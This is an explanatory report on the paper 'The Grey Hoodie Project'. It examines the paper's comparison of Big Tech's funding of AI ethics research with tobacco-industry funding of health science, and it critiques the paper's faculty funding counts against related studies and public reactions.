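# The Grey Hoodie Project: Big Tech's funding of AI ethics research compared with Big Tobacco's funding of health research

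## What the paper argues and the tobacco history it draws on

"The Grey Hoodie Project: Big Tobacco, Big Tech, and the threat on academic integrity" is a research paper about who funds academic work on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and how that funding may affect it. Two brothers, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, wrote the paper. Mohamed was then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Toronto who had interned at Google, and Moustafa was at Harvard Medical School. They posted a preprint in September 2020, and the final version appeared in 2021 at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

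The Abdallas use "AI ethics" to mean any research on AI's effects on society, such as whether a hiring program treats women unfairly or whether the police should use facial recognition. Governments rely on academics' advice about such questions when they write rules for technology companies, and those companies fund much of the research. The Abdallas argue that this money can bias the research in the companies' favour, much as cigarette companies' money biased research on smoking. They want anyone who studies the effects of these technologies to be financially independent of the companies that sell them.

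*The Grey Hoodie Project* is mainly about conflict of interest, meaning a tie that could bias a person's professional judgement, whether or not it does. On this account, funding can distort research even when everyone involved means well, and the paper does not claim to prove that technology companies set out to corrupt anyone. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), Abdalla said that "no one needs to be acting maliciously" for this to happen. The Abdalla brothers do allege intent in some individual episodes. One concerns Google executives who planned a conference to shift the debate on antitrust law and invited a "token Google critic" for balance. The general thesis does not depend on any one of these episodes.

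"The Grey Hoodie Project" counts 14 companies as Big Tech. Ten are American: Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Uber. The other four are Alibaba, Huawei, Samsung and Element AI. The authors chose the companies informally. Mohamed Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that they asked researchers in their department which companies they regarded as Big Tech. The list is a little odd, since it includes Element AI, a Canadian start-up, and leaves out Oracle. Abdalla argued that the omissions don't weaken the paper's argument because a longer list could only turn up more academics with ties to the companies, which is right as far as the count goes.

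### How cigarette companies paid for science

Surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer as early as 1939, and a landmark article in the medical journal *JAMA* confirmed the link in 1950. In 1952 *Reader's Digest* brought the news to a mass readership in an article titled "Cancer by the Carton". Demand for cigarettes fell, and the heads of the largest American cigarette companies turned to John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them that they would do better to support science than to shun it.

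In 1954, the tobacco companies took out a full-page newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in which they called people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business". Mohamed Abdalla estimates that about 43 million people saw it. That year the companies also founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research) to fund research. In public, they said this research would be independent and would examine whether smoking caused lung cancer.

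Outsiders learned the council's purpose only from the companies' internal files. Whistle-blowers leaked papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson in the mid-1990s, and lawsuits by American states brought out millions more from 1998. Lisa Bero, who worked on these documents from the start, describes the council in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency. Bero writes that the companies set it up for public relations, to convince people that nobody had proved the hazards of smoking. The council had a scientific advisory board of respected researchers, but some grants bypassed the board. From 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions, and between 1972 and 1991 the council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects" that lawyers helped choose and design.

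Bero and her co-authors concluded in *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) that scientific merit "played little role" in selecting outside projects. In a 1978 memo to his chairman, Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, described what did matter. He wrote that the council had started as a public relations effort, but its special projects had also become a way to find scientists and doctors "who might serve as industry witnesses" in court or before legislators.

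Much of the money went to research that drew attention away from cigarettes. Law firms that worked for the industry paid for studies of genetic factors in lung disease, and of stress and low-protein diets. Later, in 1988, as evidence grew that second-hand smoke was harmful, three cigarette companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research. A board of scientists reviewed one group of the Center's projects, and 70 per cent of those dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. A board of tobacco executives chose the other group, and almost two-thirds of those were about second-hand smoke, mostly about how much of it people breathe rather than how it affects them. Bero suggests that the companies used the first group to gain credibility and the second to support their arguments at hearings.

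Some tobacco money came with no visible conditions. In the 1990s, Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reported that Rockefeller University had taken $7.2 million between 1975 and 1988 from the company that became RJR Nabisco. A university spokesperson called the gift "completely unrestricted". Such gifts matter to the comparison because most of what technology companies give universities looks more like the Rockefeller money than like a lawyer's special project.

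*The Grey Hoodie Project* takes its name from Project Whitecoat, a secret plan that the cigarette company Philip Morris and its law firm, Covington and Burling, drew up in the late 1980s to recruit European scientists against restrictions on second-hand smoke. Mohamed Abdalla explained to the Future of Life Institute that computer scientists don't wear white coats and are more likely to wear a grey hoodie. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science* draws on notes that Sharon Boyse, a scientist at British American Tobacco, took at a meeting in London in February 1988. Philip Morris wanted scientists with no earlier connection to the industry. Coordinators or lawyers would ask candidates whether they were interested in indoor air quality problems, without mentioning tobacco, and would then collect their CVs and reject the "anti-smokers". By 1990 the law firm boasted that one consultant advised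 a House of Commons committee and that another had become an editor of *The Lancet*. A third was researching whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer.

The 1998 settlement between the companies and the American states dissolved the council and the indoor air centre, and a 2006 court ruling forbade American tobacco companies to rebuild them in form or function, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts. The companies' files had also led public health to shift from partnership with the industry towards treating its money as a problem in itself. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates this shift to 1995, the year of the first studies of the files. The Abdallas want computer science to make the same shift without waiting for a lawsuit.

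"The Grey Hoodie Project" identifies four purposes that paying academics served for tobacco companies: to give a company a responsible public image, to influence universities and the events they hold, to influence what individual scientists study, and to find receptive academics whom the company could use. The paper looks for a counterpart to each in the technology industry.

### A responsible public image

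The tobacco companies used the Council for Tobacco Research partly as evidence of their good faith. During one product liability trial, the industry's lawyers presented a list of all the universities and medical schools that the council supported. The Abdallas compare this with Google's habit of announcing how many papers on responsible AI its staff publish in a year. Their main counterpart to the council is the Partnership on AI, a membership body that Microsoft, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. Universities and charities joined later. The Abdallas say that those later members lent the partnership their good names but had little power over its direction.

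They took this from *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, a 2019 article in The Intercept by Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, a member of the Partnership. The article contains the statement that no non-profit "has any power in PAI", quoted from an internal email that one of Ochigame's colleagues at the lab wrote during a dispute. In late 2018 the Partnership's staff had asked academic members to help with a statement on a Californian bill that expanded the use of algorithms to decide who should stay in jail before trial. Ochigame's group opposed such algorithms outright. They found that the draft treated the problem as a technical one that better data could fix, and they urged the lab's director, Joichi Ito, to leave the Partnership.

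One angry email is thin evidence, but there is some support for it. Ito complained to a financier that the Partnership's people "water down stuff we try to say", although the lab remained a member. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020 after about a year, writing of an "increasingly smaller role for civil society". In its letter, which VentureBeat quoted, Access Now added that it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitude of its member companies. It had also wanted, but did not get, support for a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. However, the staff added a concession to the Californian statement after the criticism, noting that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a risk score alone. The Partnership on AI (2021) describes its work as connecting the people who build AI systems with those the systems affect.

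The Partnership therefore resembled the tobacco council in its effect, but apparently not in its origins. Companies gained respectability by associating with the other members, and dissenting members could do little about it. Brown & Williamson's own papers show that the tobacco council was a public relations project from its first day. But Ito wrote that Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who helped set up the Partnership, had meant it to be "much more substantive" and that it had drifted, and no document contradicts him.

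### Universities and their events

The Abdallas take their tobacco example from their own city, where law students at the University of Toronto had helped to bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling cigarettes to a minor. Imperial Tobacco then withheld its money from a conference at the law faculty, and a company spokesperson said the students were biting the hand that fed them. Mohamed Abdalla argues that companies rarely have to withhold money, because organisers who depend on a sponsor will avoid conflict with it on their own.

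The Grey Hoodie Project compares Big Tobacco's funding of health research with Big Tech's sponsorship of the conferences where AI researchers publish. NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, had at least two Big Tech companies among its top-tier sponsors every year from 2015, and more than five in the years just before the paper. NeurIPS is mostly a technical meeting, and companies that depend on algorithms have obvious reasons to support it. Their sponsorship of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, is harder to explain by technical interest. Google was a top sponsor in each of FAccT's first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook were top sponsors in two. The Intercept also names all three companies among FAccT's sponsors. The paper also examines who organised the ethics workshops at NeurIPS. Over five years, only one had no organiser from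 Big Tech, a 2018 workshop on AI in financial services that featured the heads of AI groups at large banks.

These facts establish access, but not whether it changed what anyone said at the conferences. The Abdallas report no case in which a technology company withdrew its funding as Imperial Tobacco did. Mohamed Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that events with tobacco sponsors produced more skewed and lower-quality work than other events. He said nobody could repeat the test in AI because every event has a Big Tech sponsor.

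Bero's account of the tobacco research supports only part of this. She and her colleagues compared 297 articles from symposia on second-hand smoke with 100 journal articles. The symposium articles took the industry's side more often (46 per cent against 20) and disclosed their funding less often (22 per cent against 60). But this was a comparison of symposia with journals, and only six of the 11 symposia had tobacco sponsors. A later study by Deborah Barnes and Bero found that symposium articles were of lower quality than peer-reviewed ones, regardless of who had funded them. None of the symposia used peer review, whereas NeurIPS and FAccT do. Among 106 review articles on passive smoking, however, a tie between the author and the tobacco industry was the only factor associated with a finding of no harm. Researchers could already run this last test on AI ethics, since it compares authors and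 doesn't need a conference without sponsors.

Another Toronto example is the Vector Institute, an AI research centre that gets about a third of its money from industry and has had a Google vice-president among its faculty. The Abdallas observe that it has kept largely quiet about ethical questions concerning its funders, but add that the funders are not necessarily the reason. Mohamed was affiliated with Vector and received some of its money, so he was in a good position to know that silence is weak evidence of funders' influence.

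### The questions researchers ask

According to earlier research that Mohamed Abdalla cites, the tobacco council refused any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. Tobacco companies also worked with politicians to cut off federal funds for Stanton Glantz, a prominent critic at the University of California, San Francisco. The paper describes no similar case involving technology companies.

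The most original part of the paper's argument is its explanation of how company funding influences research. Technology companies give so many grants and awards that the Abdallas call them a pseudo-granting body. The employees who choose the winners have usually been at the company for years, and people who stay and rise tend to share its outlook, which the Abdallas say includes faith in markets and in technical fixes for social problems. These employees sincerely find proposals with the same outlook more promising. Academics need grants to get hired and to get tenure, so they notice which proposals win and adjust their research questions, perhaps only slightly. Internships and fellowships expose young researchers to the same outlook before they have formed their own. All this can happen without anyone lying or even thinking about public relations. The Abdallas support their argument with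 a count of computer science faculty at four universities, which found that a majority of the AI ethics researchers with known funding had taken Big Tech money.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* uses Google as direct evidence that a company shapes research questions. The final version mentions leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". The September preprint cannot have included this example, because Reuters broke the story on 23 December 2020, in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). The reporters, Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin, had seen internal web pages about a new review of "sensitive topics". Google's researchers were to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on such a topic. The topics included face analysis and categorisations of race, gender or political affiliation. Insurance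 Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), which carried the same story, lists others, including the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and any study of bias in Google's own services. Three employees told Dave and Dastin that the policy had begun in June. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

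The instruction to "take great care to strike a positive tone" was narrower than the headline suggests. It came from one senior manager who was reviewing one study of content recommendation, the technology that picks the next video on YouTube, shortly before publication. The manager added that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges". According to the passage of the Reuters story that Hasnain reproduces in an online reading log, a draft of the study had raised concerns about disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation.

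The Google story is good evidence about how a company treats its own staff, and it quite closely resembles how Brown & Williamson's legal department controlled the circulation of the tobacco company's internal scientific reports. The purposes differed, since those lawyers wanted to keep evidence out of court. The story is much weaker evidence about universities, because it involves academics only when they write papers with Google employees. The Abdallas suggest that grants to university researchers "may undergo similar public relations clearances", but they offer this only as a possibility and had no example of a technology company refusing a grant because of the research question.

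### Receptive academics

The paper's tobacco example for the last purpose is Whitecoat, and its Big Tech example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. According to Ochigame, Ito said he had informally advised Schmidt on which academic AI ethicists Schmidt's private foundation should fund. Stephen Downes singled out this passage in a note on Ochigame's article. The Abdallas also cite the article's account of Schmidt asking Ito whether to fund a certain professor, who later became an expert consultant to the Pentagon's innovation board, which Schmidt chaired.

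Schmidt's request for names has very little in common with Whitecoat. The account is Ito's own recollection, as Ochigame reports it. The money was to come from Schmidt's foundation, not Google, and donors ordinarily ask experts for names. Whether the request resembles what Philip Morris did depends on what Schmidt was selecting for, and neither Ito nor Ochigame says that he wanted people friendly to the industry. That is Mohamed Abdalla's own supposition. He supposes that Schmidt holds views about technology companies that most AI ethicists would reject, and would amplify an ethicist who agreed with him. Schmidt has continued to give large sums to universities. Wallach (2022), an ethicist with a long affiliation to Yale, wrote of his alarm when Yale accepted $15.3 million from Schmidt for a programme on AI and national power. That gift was public and bore Schmidt's name, whereas Philip Morris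 took care to keep tobacco out of the first conversation.

The brothers have better evidence in a case that concerns competition law more than AI ethics. The Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc* (2017) listed 330 papers on policy questions of interest to Google, published between 2005 and 2017, whose authors had Google funding directly or through an institution. In 65 per cent of cases the authors did not disclose the funding. About a third of the papers dealt with antitrust, and their number peaked in 2012, while American and European regulators were investigating the company. Schmidt cited one of these authors in written answers to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded the paper. The secrecy, the timing and the use of research before legislators all resemble the practices shown in the tobacco files. Google replied that the campaign group behind the report took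 much of its money from Oracle, a rival. Mohamed Abdalla enjoys that reply because Google thereby concedes that one should distrust research funded by a technology company.

Abdalla is cautious about what the paper's individual examples can establish. One is a professor at George Mason University who had indirect Google funding, criticised the antitrust scrutiny of Google, and then joined the Federal Trade Commission, which afterwards dropped its case against the company. Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that he considered this example "quite weak". Google might have funded the professor because he already held those views, the funding might have led him to hold them, or neither might be true. Abdalla said he had no proof of any of these explanations.

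## How the paper counted researchers' ties, and what the numbers show

The claim that technology companies act as a pseudo-granting body is based on a count of professors. Abdalla and Abdalla started with the computer science faculty lists of four leading research universities: Toronto, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. They kept only tenure-track professors in research posts who had not retired, which left 267 people.

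The brothers searched departmental pages, personal websites and CVs. They counted professors as working on AI based on their listed research interests, and as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper since 2015 on AI's ethics or its effects on society. The ethics test is loose, since a theorist who once co-wrote a paper on fairness would pass. The choice of departments also leaves out the lawyers, philosophers and sociologists who study AI ethics full time.

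The Abdallas then tried to find out whether each person had ever won a grant or award from one of the 14 Big Tech companies, received funding from one for any part of their doctoral or postdoctoral work, or worked for one, even as an intern, consultant or visiting researcher. A grant or award counts as direct funding, and any of the three counts as a financial tie. When a professor's website gave too little information, the Abdallas recorded "unknown" and left that person out of their main percentages. They assumed that posted CVs were complete, so they recorded a "no" for an award that a professor had received but not listed.

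| Faculty group | People | Direct funding, known cases | Unknown | Any financial tie, known cases | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 118 | 125 of 148 (84%) | 119 |
| AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 52 | 75 of 85 (88%) | 50 |
| Ethics of AI | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 16 | 32 of 33 (97%) | 16 |

Google was the most common source of direct funding, with 44 recipients, followed by Microsoft with 25.

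The published tables contain a copying error, though it doesn't affect these totals. In the table of AI faculty with any financial tie, the rows for Stanford and Berkeley repeat those from the ethics table, so the four universities add up to 103 people instead of the stated 135. The stated total looks right, because subtracting Toronto and MIT leaves 62, which is the number of AI faculty listed for Stanford (29) and Berkeley (33) in the table on direct funding. The table of funders has a smaller error. IBM's figures for the four universities are identical to Amazon's and add up to 14, but the stated total is 13.

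### What the unknown cases do to the percentages

The brothers could not tell whether 16 of the 49 ethics faculty had received direct funding. The funded share is 19 of 49 (39 per cent) if none of the 16 had, and 35 of 49 (71 per cent) if all of them had. The count therefore doesn't establish that most of the ethics faculty in these four departments have had a grant or award from Big Tech. It is hard to guess whether most of the 16 were funded, because a professor with no grants has less to put on a website, but a senior professor with many may not keep one up to date. The brothers want every researcher to publish their full funding history because of gaps like these.

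The comparison with the rest of the AI faculty is more telling. Among known cases, companies had directly funded 58 per cent of both the AI faculty and the ethics faculty. For computer scientists who don't work on AI, the figure in the same tables is 29 of 66, or 44 per cent. So Big Tech funds AI researchers more often than it funds other computer scientists, and it funds ethics researchers about as often as others in AI. The Abdallas included the AI group because companies' general interest in AI might be "a large confounding factor". That interest seems to account for the whole difference between the ethics faculty and computer scientists at large. Their bar chart exaggerates the difference because its axis starts above zero, which they note was intentional.

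This doesn't refute the brothers' argument that money can bias ethics research whatever the company gave it for. But the count provides no evidence that companies single out ethics researchers, as Philip Morris singled out scientists for Project Whitecoat. With only 33 known cases, the count could also have missed a modest difference in either direction.

The 97 per cent figure is the most striking in the paper and the least reliable. One internship is enough for a "yes", even if nothing else is known about the person, but a "no" requires information on all three questions. When information is missing, people without ties are therefore more likely than people with ties to be counted as unknown, which makes the percentage with ties among known cases too high.

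Of MIT's nine ethics faculty, two had received direct funding from Big Tech, two had not, and five were unknown. When the question widened to any financial tie, the two who had not received direct funding also became unknown, because the brothers now needed to know about their graduate funding and past jobs. That left two with a tie, none without one, and seven unknown. At Stanford and Berkeley, the wider question changed at least one unknown case at each school to a "yes".

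A safer figure, which the brothers also report, is that at least 32 of the 49 faculty in these departments who had written on AI ethics (65 per cent) had received money from Big Tech in some form at some time. This is the strongest result in the count. For 13 of the 32, the brothers had found no grant or award, only graduate funding or a job. They say they don't mean that a fellowship consciously affects a professor's views ten years later. They suggest that exposure to a company's outlook has a subtler effect, but the count does not test this.

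The Abdallas also describe their result too strongly. They write that 58 per cent of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", and conclude that the companies can influence what these people work on. But they measured whether someone had ever received an award. The 58 per cent therefore includes a professor who won one Google grant 15 years ago and never applied again, but excludes one who applies every year and always fails. The paper gives no dates or amounts, so a reader can't tell whether anyone's laboratory depends on the companies now, or whether the money came before or after the ethics paper.

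A second, smaller count covers *Nature* and *Science*, which reach many readers outside computer science. The brothers searched both journals for commentary articles published after 2015, using "machine learning" together with "fairness", "bias", "ethics", "racist" or "disparity". They found 68, removed those by the journals' own journalists, and judged that 17 of the remaining 51 were about AI and its effects on society. Ten of the 17 (59 per cent) had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to Big Tech. The brothers call the 17 the position papers "ever published" on the subject, but their search covered only five phrases and a few years of two journals. Articles with more authors are also more likely to have at least one with a tie. Still, the count usefully shows that the ties extend to articles written for a general scientific audience.

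### How others quoted the figures

Journalists and researchers who repeated the figures often dropped the word "known" or applied a percentage to the wrong group. Slashdot's *Many Top AI Researchers Get Financial Backing From Big Tech* reproduces a WIRED article that gets the details right, including the 52 AI faculty whose funding the brothers could not determine. But Slashdot's summary line applies the 58 per cent figure to "faculty at four prominent universities", when it covers only AI faculty. VentureBeat wrote that nearly 60 per cent of tenure-track research faculty with known funding had taken Big Tech money, but the figure for all faculty is 52 per cent.

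The press reported the ethics figure little more accurately. *Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar* (2021), an article in The Register, reported that 58 per cent of "AI ethics faculties" had received funding, without mentioning the unknown cases. *The paper has been very divisive* (Williams, 2021), in the New Statesman, attributed the figure to "surveyed" North American ethics faculty and repeated the phrase about looking to Big Tech for money. The brothers worked from websites and had not surveyed anyone in the usual sense.

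Others have also cited the wider measure without its qualifications. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* states that 84 per cent of computer science professors "receive at least some industry funding". That figure covers any financial tie, so it includes people whose only tie may be an internship long ago. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reprints the brothers' chart as evidence that "the large majority of academic CS faculty" have had Big Tech funding or jobs. The brothers found a tie for 47 per cent of all 267 professors, counting the unknown cases in the total. All 267 worked at four of the most prominent departments in North America, where companies might be expected to recruit and fund most heavily.

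Google did not dispute the numbers when The Register asked for comment. A spokesperson said the company had given more than 6,500 grants to academic and outside researchers over 15 years, and that its programmes provided "unrestricted funding to faculty and graduate students". With that many grants, it is not surprising that so many professors at leading departments have had one.

### Other counts of industry ties

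Other researchers have mostly counted papers instead of people. Their percentages tend to be lower because a professor who once won a company award counts as funded for life in the Abdallas' tables, but may write dozens of papers that no company paid for.

Shortly before the brothers' preprint came out, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) published a similar count, *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*. They searched the text of 10,772 papers from three large machine learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. Between 15 and 20 per cent of the papers by purely academic authors mentioned a company in their acknowledgements, with no clear trend over time. The share of papers that university and company researchers wrote together grew by about 3.6 percentage points a year. Only three of the more than ten thousand papers contained an explicit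 conflict-of-interest statement. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the three conferences, began to require authors to state financial conflicts, VentureBeat reported.

Hagendorff and Meding also counted words connected with social impact, and found that company papers used them no less often than academic ones. This is one of the few results about the papers' content, and it doesn't support the idea that company researchers avoid the subject. But it is only a word count, so a paper that concludes a product is fair would score the same as one that concludes it is unfair.

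*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. It identified funders from the papers' acknowledgements, which is a more direct measure than where the authors worked. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. From 2018 to 2022 it was about 10 per cent, while public and non-profit bodies funded about half of all papers. These figures are probably too low, because authors forget or omit funders. They also exclude NeurIPS, which was missing from the study's database.

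Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and ten for unfunded papers, so companies have a larger presence in the work that other researchers read. Princeton CITP cites an analysis of highly cited machine learning papers by Birhane and colleagues, which found that nearly 80 per cent of those from 2018 and 2019 had a corporate author or funder. Neither result shows that the money caused the citations. Companies may pick strong researchers, and they also release software and datasets that users have to cite.

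The title of the study by Gnewuch and Ruas also attributes "greater insularity" to industry-funded papers, meaning that they tend to cite one another. They do so about two percentage points more than average, but papers with other funding, and papers with none, show a stronger tendency to cite their own group. The groups also differ little in how concentrated their citations are by field. Industry-funded papers directed 77 per cent of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75 per cent for papers with other funding and 72 per cent for unfunded papers. This is slight evidence that industry-funded papers have a narrower focus, and it does not show whether their conclusions suit the funders.

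Two studies cover research on language processing, the branch of AI behind chatbots and machine translation. *The Elephant in the Room*, co-written by Mohamed Abdalla (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023), examines Big Tech's presence in the field. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 58,687 papers. In 27.65 per cent of them, at least one author gave a company as an affiliation, and by 2024 the share was above one in three. Bosten and Kleinberg define every such affiliation as a conflict of interest, though they say explicitly that a conflict need not be a problem in itself. They did not look at grants, so a professor with a large Google award who lists only a university address counts as purely academic. They also did not analyse the papers' content.

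Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, made the general objection in a comment below the Princeton post that such figures are no evidence that companies control the research agenda. He thought the influence might even run the other way, because companies have hired so many professors that people with academic habits may be setting the agenda there. Counts of affiliations and grants can't show which way the influence runs.

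### Research on social media

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, come closest to testing whether research by people with industry ties differs from other research. They study social media, not AI ethics, but two of the companies they cover, Meta (formerly Facebook) and Google, are central to the Abdallas' argument. They collected 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and looked for authors whom Meta, Google, Microsoft or X had employed or funded, or who had collaborated with those companies' staff. They counted only ties within the three to five years for which the journal's own rules require disclosure. This is much stricter than the Abdallas' rule, which counted ties "at any time".

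Even so, 49 per cent of the articles had such a tie. Only 20 per cent of all the articles contained information that would have let a reader identify one. The team found ties in public records for 42 per cent of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests. The most common kind of tie was collaboration with company staff, which may involve no money, so the 49 per cent is not a rate of funding.

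Bak-Coleman and colleagues treated an author as independent when they found no tie, whereas the Abdallas set unclear cases aside. The 49 per cent is therefore a minimum, comparable in this respect to the Abdallas' 65 per cent, not their 97. It may be far too low, because when the team checked journal editors' CVs against public records, only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in those records.

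The ties are also concentrated in a small group. Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with many articles in these journals nearly always had ties. Among the academics who edited the articles, 34 per cent did. After adding an estimate for anonymous reviewers, the team calculated that about 80 per cent of the articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with ties. The reviewer estimate is less certain because it relies on 82 reviewers who had agreed to let the journals name them. Without it, the figure is 66 per cent.

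The team sorted the articles into five groups according to the works they cited, to check whether industry ties were related to topic. If they weren't, each group should have had about the same share of articles with ties. This was true of mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks. Articles with ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, much of which consists of experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harms from the platforms' design. This fits the suspicion that companies prefer research that puts the blame on users. But the share of articles with ties was not unusual in mental health research, which is at least as awkward a subject for social media companies.

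Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't say what produced the pattern. Company money may have changed what researchers chose to study, or companies may have supported people who already studied subjects convenient to them, a process known as industrial selection. The team also compared only topics, not the findings of articles on the same topic. None of these counts shows whether AI ethics papers with industry ties reach different findings from papers without them, a comparison Barnes and Bero made for reviews of passive smoking research.

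## Whether the comparison with tobacco holds

The Abdallas' argument lacks direct evidence that industry ties change what AI ethics papers find, so it depends heavily on the comparison with tobacco. Readers disagreed sharply about whether that comparison is fair.

In the eight months after the preprint appeared, WIRED, VentureBeat, The Register and the New Statesman all covered it, mostly by explaining its argument and repeating its figures. Academic reviewers disagreed about it. Mohamed Abdalla told The Register (*Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar*) that every reviewer at FAccT, one of the conferences whose sponsorship the paper criticises, had given it the lowest possible score. Williams reported in the New Statesman that academics at a conference, probably FAccT, had rejected it as "conspiratorial". At the conference that published the paper, two of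 the three reviewers gave it the highest score and the third gave it the next highest.

That charge has some basis in the paper's wording. Abdalla and Abdalla wrote in the preprint's abstract that Big Tech "is actively distorting" academia, then softened this to "can actively distort" in the final version. They disclaim any proof of intent, but they explain the paper's name as a reference to "the buying out of technical academics", which implies intent.

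Few academics supported the brothers openly. Mohamed told The Register that, apart from MIT professor Max Tegmark and the brothers' own supervisors, no professor had contacted them to endorse their ideas. He thought some were wary of discussing a sensitive topic, but believed many simply disagreed.

### Comparing harms and comparing tactics

One objection is that technology does far less harm than smoking and far more good. In *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2026) writes that she and her colleagues heard this objection after comparing the two industries. The complaints they received often came from academics who worked with technology companies or had funding from them.

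Abdalla and Abdalla accept most of this objection. They write that people largely regard Big Tech's overall effect on society as positive, and that it is easier to point to a smoker's death than to show that Facebook's algorithms damage democracy. The companies are also often involved in any harm only indirectly, as when the police use facial recognition that a company sold them.

Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), a British charity that campaigns against tobacco, published *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026) after Denmark's prime minister said she would rather have her children smoke than be alone on social media. ASH points out that tobacco kills nearly two-thirds of long-term users, and it sees little value in ranking other products against that. But it thinks people can usefully compare how industries behave when regulation threatens their profits. The Grey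 Hoodie Project makes this second kind of comparison. The death toll from smoking doesn't refute it, because a company can bias research on a fairly safe product too.

The difference in harm affects how to interpret doubt. Frank Pasquale, a professor at Brooklyn Law School who has written a book about secret algorithms, told The Register he was particularly struck that many academics now talk about the harms of YouTube much as tobacco companies used to talk about smoking, when they asked who could really know whether it caused cancer. But the tobacco companies publicly disputed evidence that they accepted in private, whereas an academic who says the evidence on YouTube is mixed may be right.

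When harms are hard to trace, small choices of method can decide whether researchers find them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta's work with academics on the 2020 American election. The researchers found that leaving Meta's platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent. If leaving had no real effect, a result at least that large would turn up by chance 1.5 per cent of the time, which normally counts as statistically significant. The researchers had tested many outcomes, so they corrected for the greater risk of a fluke, which raised the figure to 7.6 per cent. That missed the usual 5 per cent threshold, though Meta had accepted anything below 10 per cent in a study of how its platform benefits people's well-being.

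The correction was good practice. The contrast between the two studies shows how a company could make its products look better without falsifying anything, by testing harms more strictly than benefits, but two studies aren't enough to establish that Meta has a policy of doing this.

### Peer review and access to data

Some early readers told Abdalla and Abdalla that peer review would protect AI ethics research from bias. The brothers reply that medicine and public health also have peer review, and that neither field considers it a solution to conflicts of interest.

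Reviewers can judge only what researchers submit. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts at once. They know of no paper Facebook has published about a measure that failed, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban was the company's first attempt or the first that worked. During the election research, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content without disclosing them. The measures reduced such content, but the reviewers and editors didn't know about them when they accepted the work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters on factories only while someone measures the pollution. Editors and reviewers may also have industry ties, as the same team found in a later count of social media papers.

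Defenders of industry ties also argue that researchers need the companies' data and computers. The Abdallas agree that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to systems they protect as trade secrets, so even academics who want to do good have to accept a conflict of interest. In this respect, technology is a worse case than tobacco. Epidemiologists could compare smokers with non-smokers without a tobacco company's permission, but researchers often can't find out what a social media platform showed its users unless the company helps.

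Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the problems researchers face when they depend on technology companies for data. Researchers who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for the data. They had already produced several papers when they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users with identifiable political preferences. There is no sign that Facebook did this on purpose. For an election research project, Meta chose two lead academics who already had ties to the company, and it had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

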